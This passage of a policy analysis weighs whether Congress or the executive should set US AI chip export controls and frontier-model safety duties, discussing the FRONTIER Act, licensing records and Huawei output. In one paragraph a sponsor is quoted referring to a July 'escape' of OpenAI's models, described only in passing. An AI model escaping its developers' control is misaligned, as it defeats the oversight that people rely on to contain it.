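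Democrats will control both chambers in January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Their House majority could pass Trahan's bill, but most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A strong testing requirement therefore needs Republican votes, and probably Trump's signature, to become law before 2029.

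### Statutory duties or executive discretion?

Supporters of new chip laws do not trust the executive branch to keep its own limits. Licensing records that Mast released in November show that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026. Tencent alone had approval for 150,000, more than earlier press reports suggested. None had shipped by then, but Congress could have stopped the shipments only by passing a law. Banks has argued since March that Congress must write the controls itself.

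Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by contrast, defends discretion. In it, a former congressman regrets voting in 1998 to regulate commercial satellites as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and he expects the new bills to benefit Chinese chipmakers in the same way. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

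The satellite case is a fair warning about rules that are hard to repeal. The comparison is weaker for Chinese chips, because Huawei's output depends heavily on memory and machines that it cannot easily buy or replace. The chip bills would also change less than he suggests, since BIS already applies a presumption of denial to Blackwell sales to China. They would mainly stop this president or the next from changing that policy without Congress.

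Senator Mark Warner argues that not every company would have held back a dangerous frontier model as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* quotes him asking "who can we rely on before this gets released into the wild?" and reports that Trump and Senate Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz were content to let companies police themselves. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said incidents like the July escape of OpenAI's models "shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

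The best argument for flexibility is that statutes go out of date. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise its 10^26 computing threshold but, according to its summary, not lower it. Congress would therefore have to act before the law could cover a dangerous model that needed less computing power. This is a good reason to let an agency adjust the threshold in both directions, but a much weaker reason to leave the duty itself to a president, who cannot create one by executive order alone.
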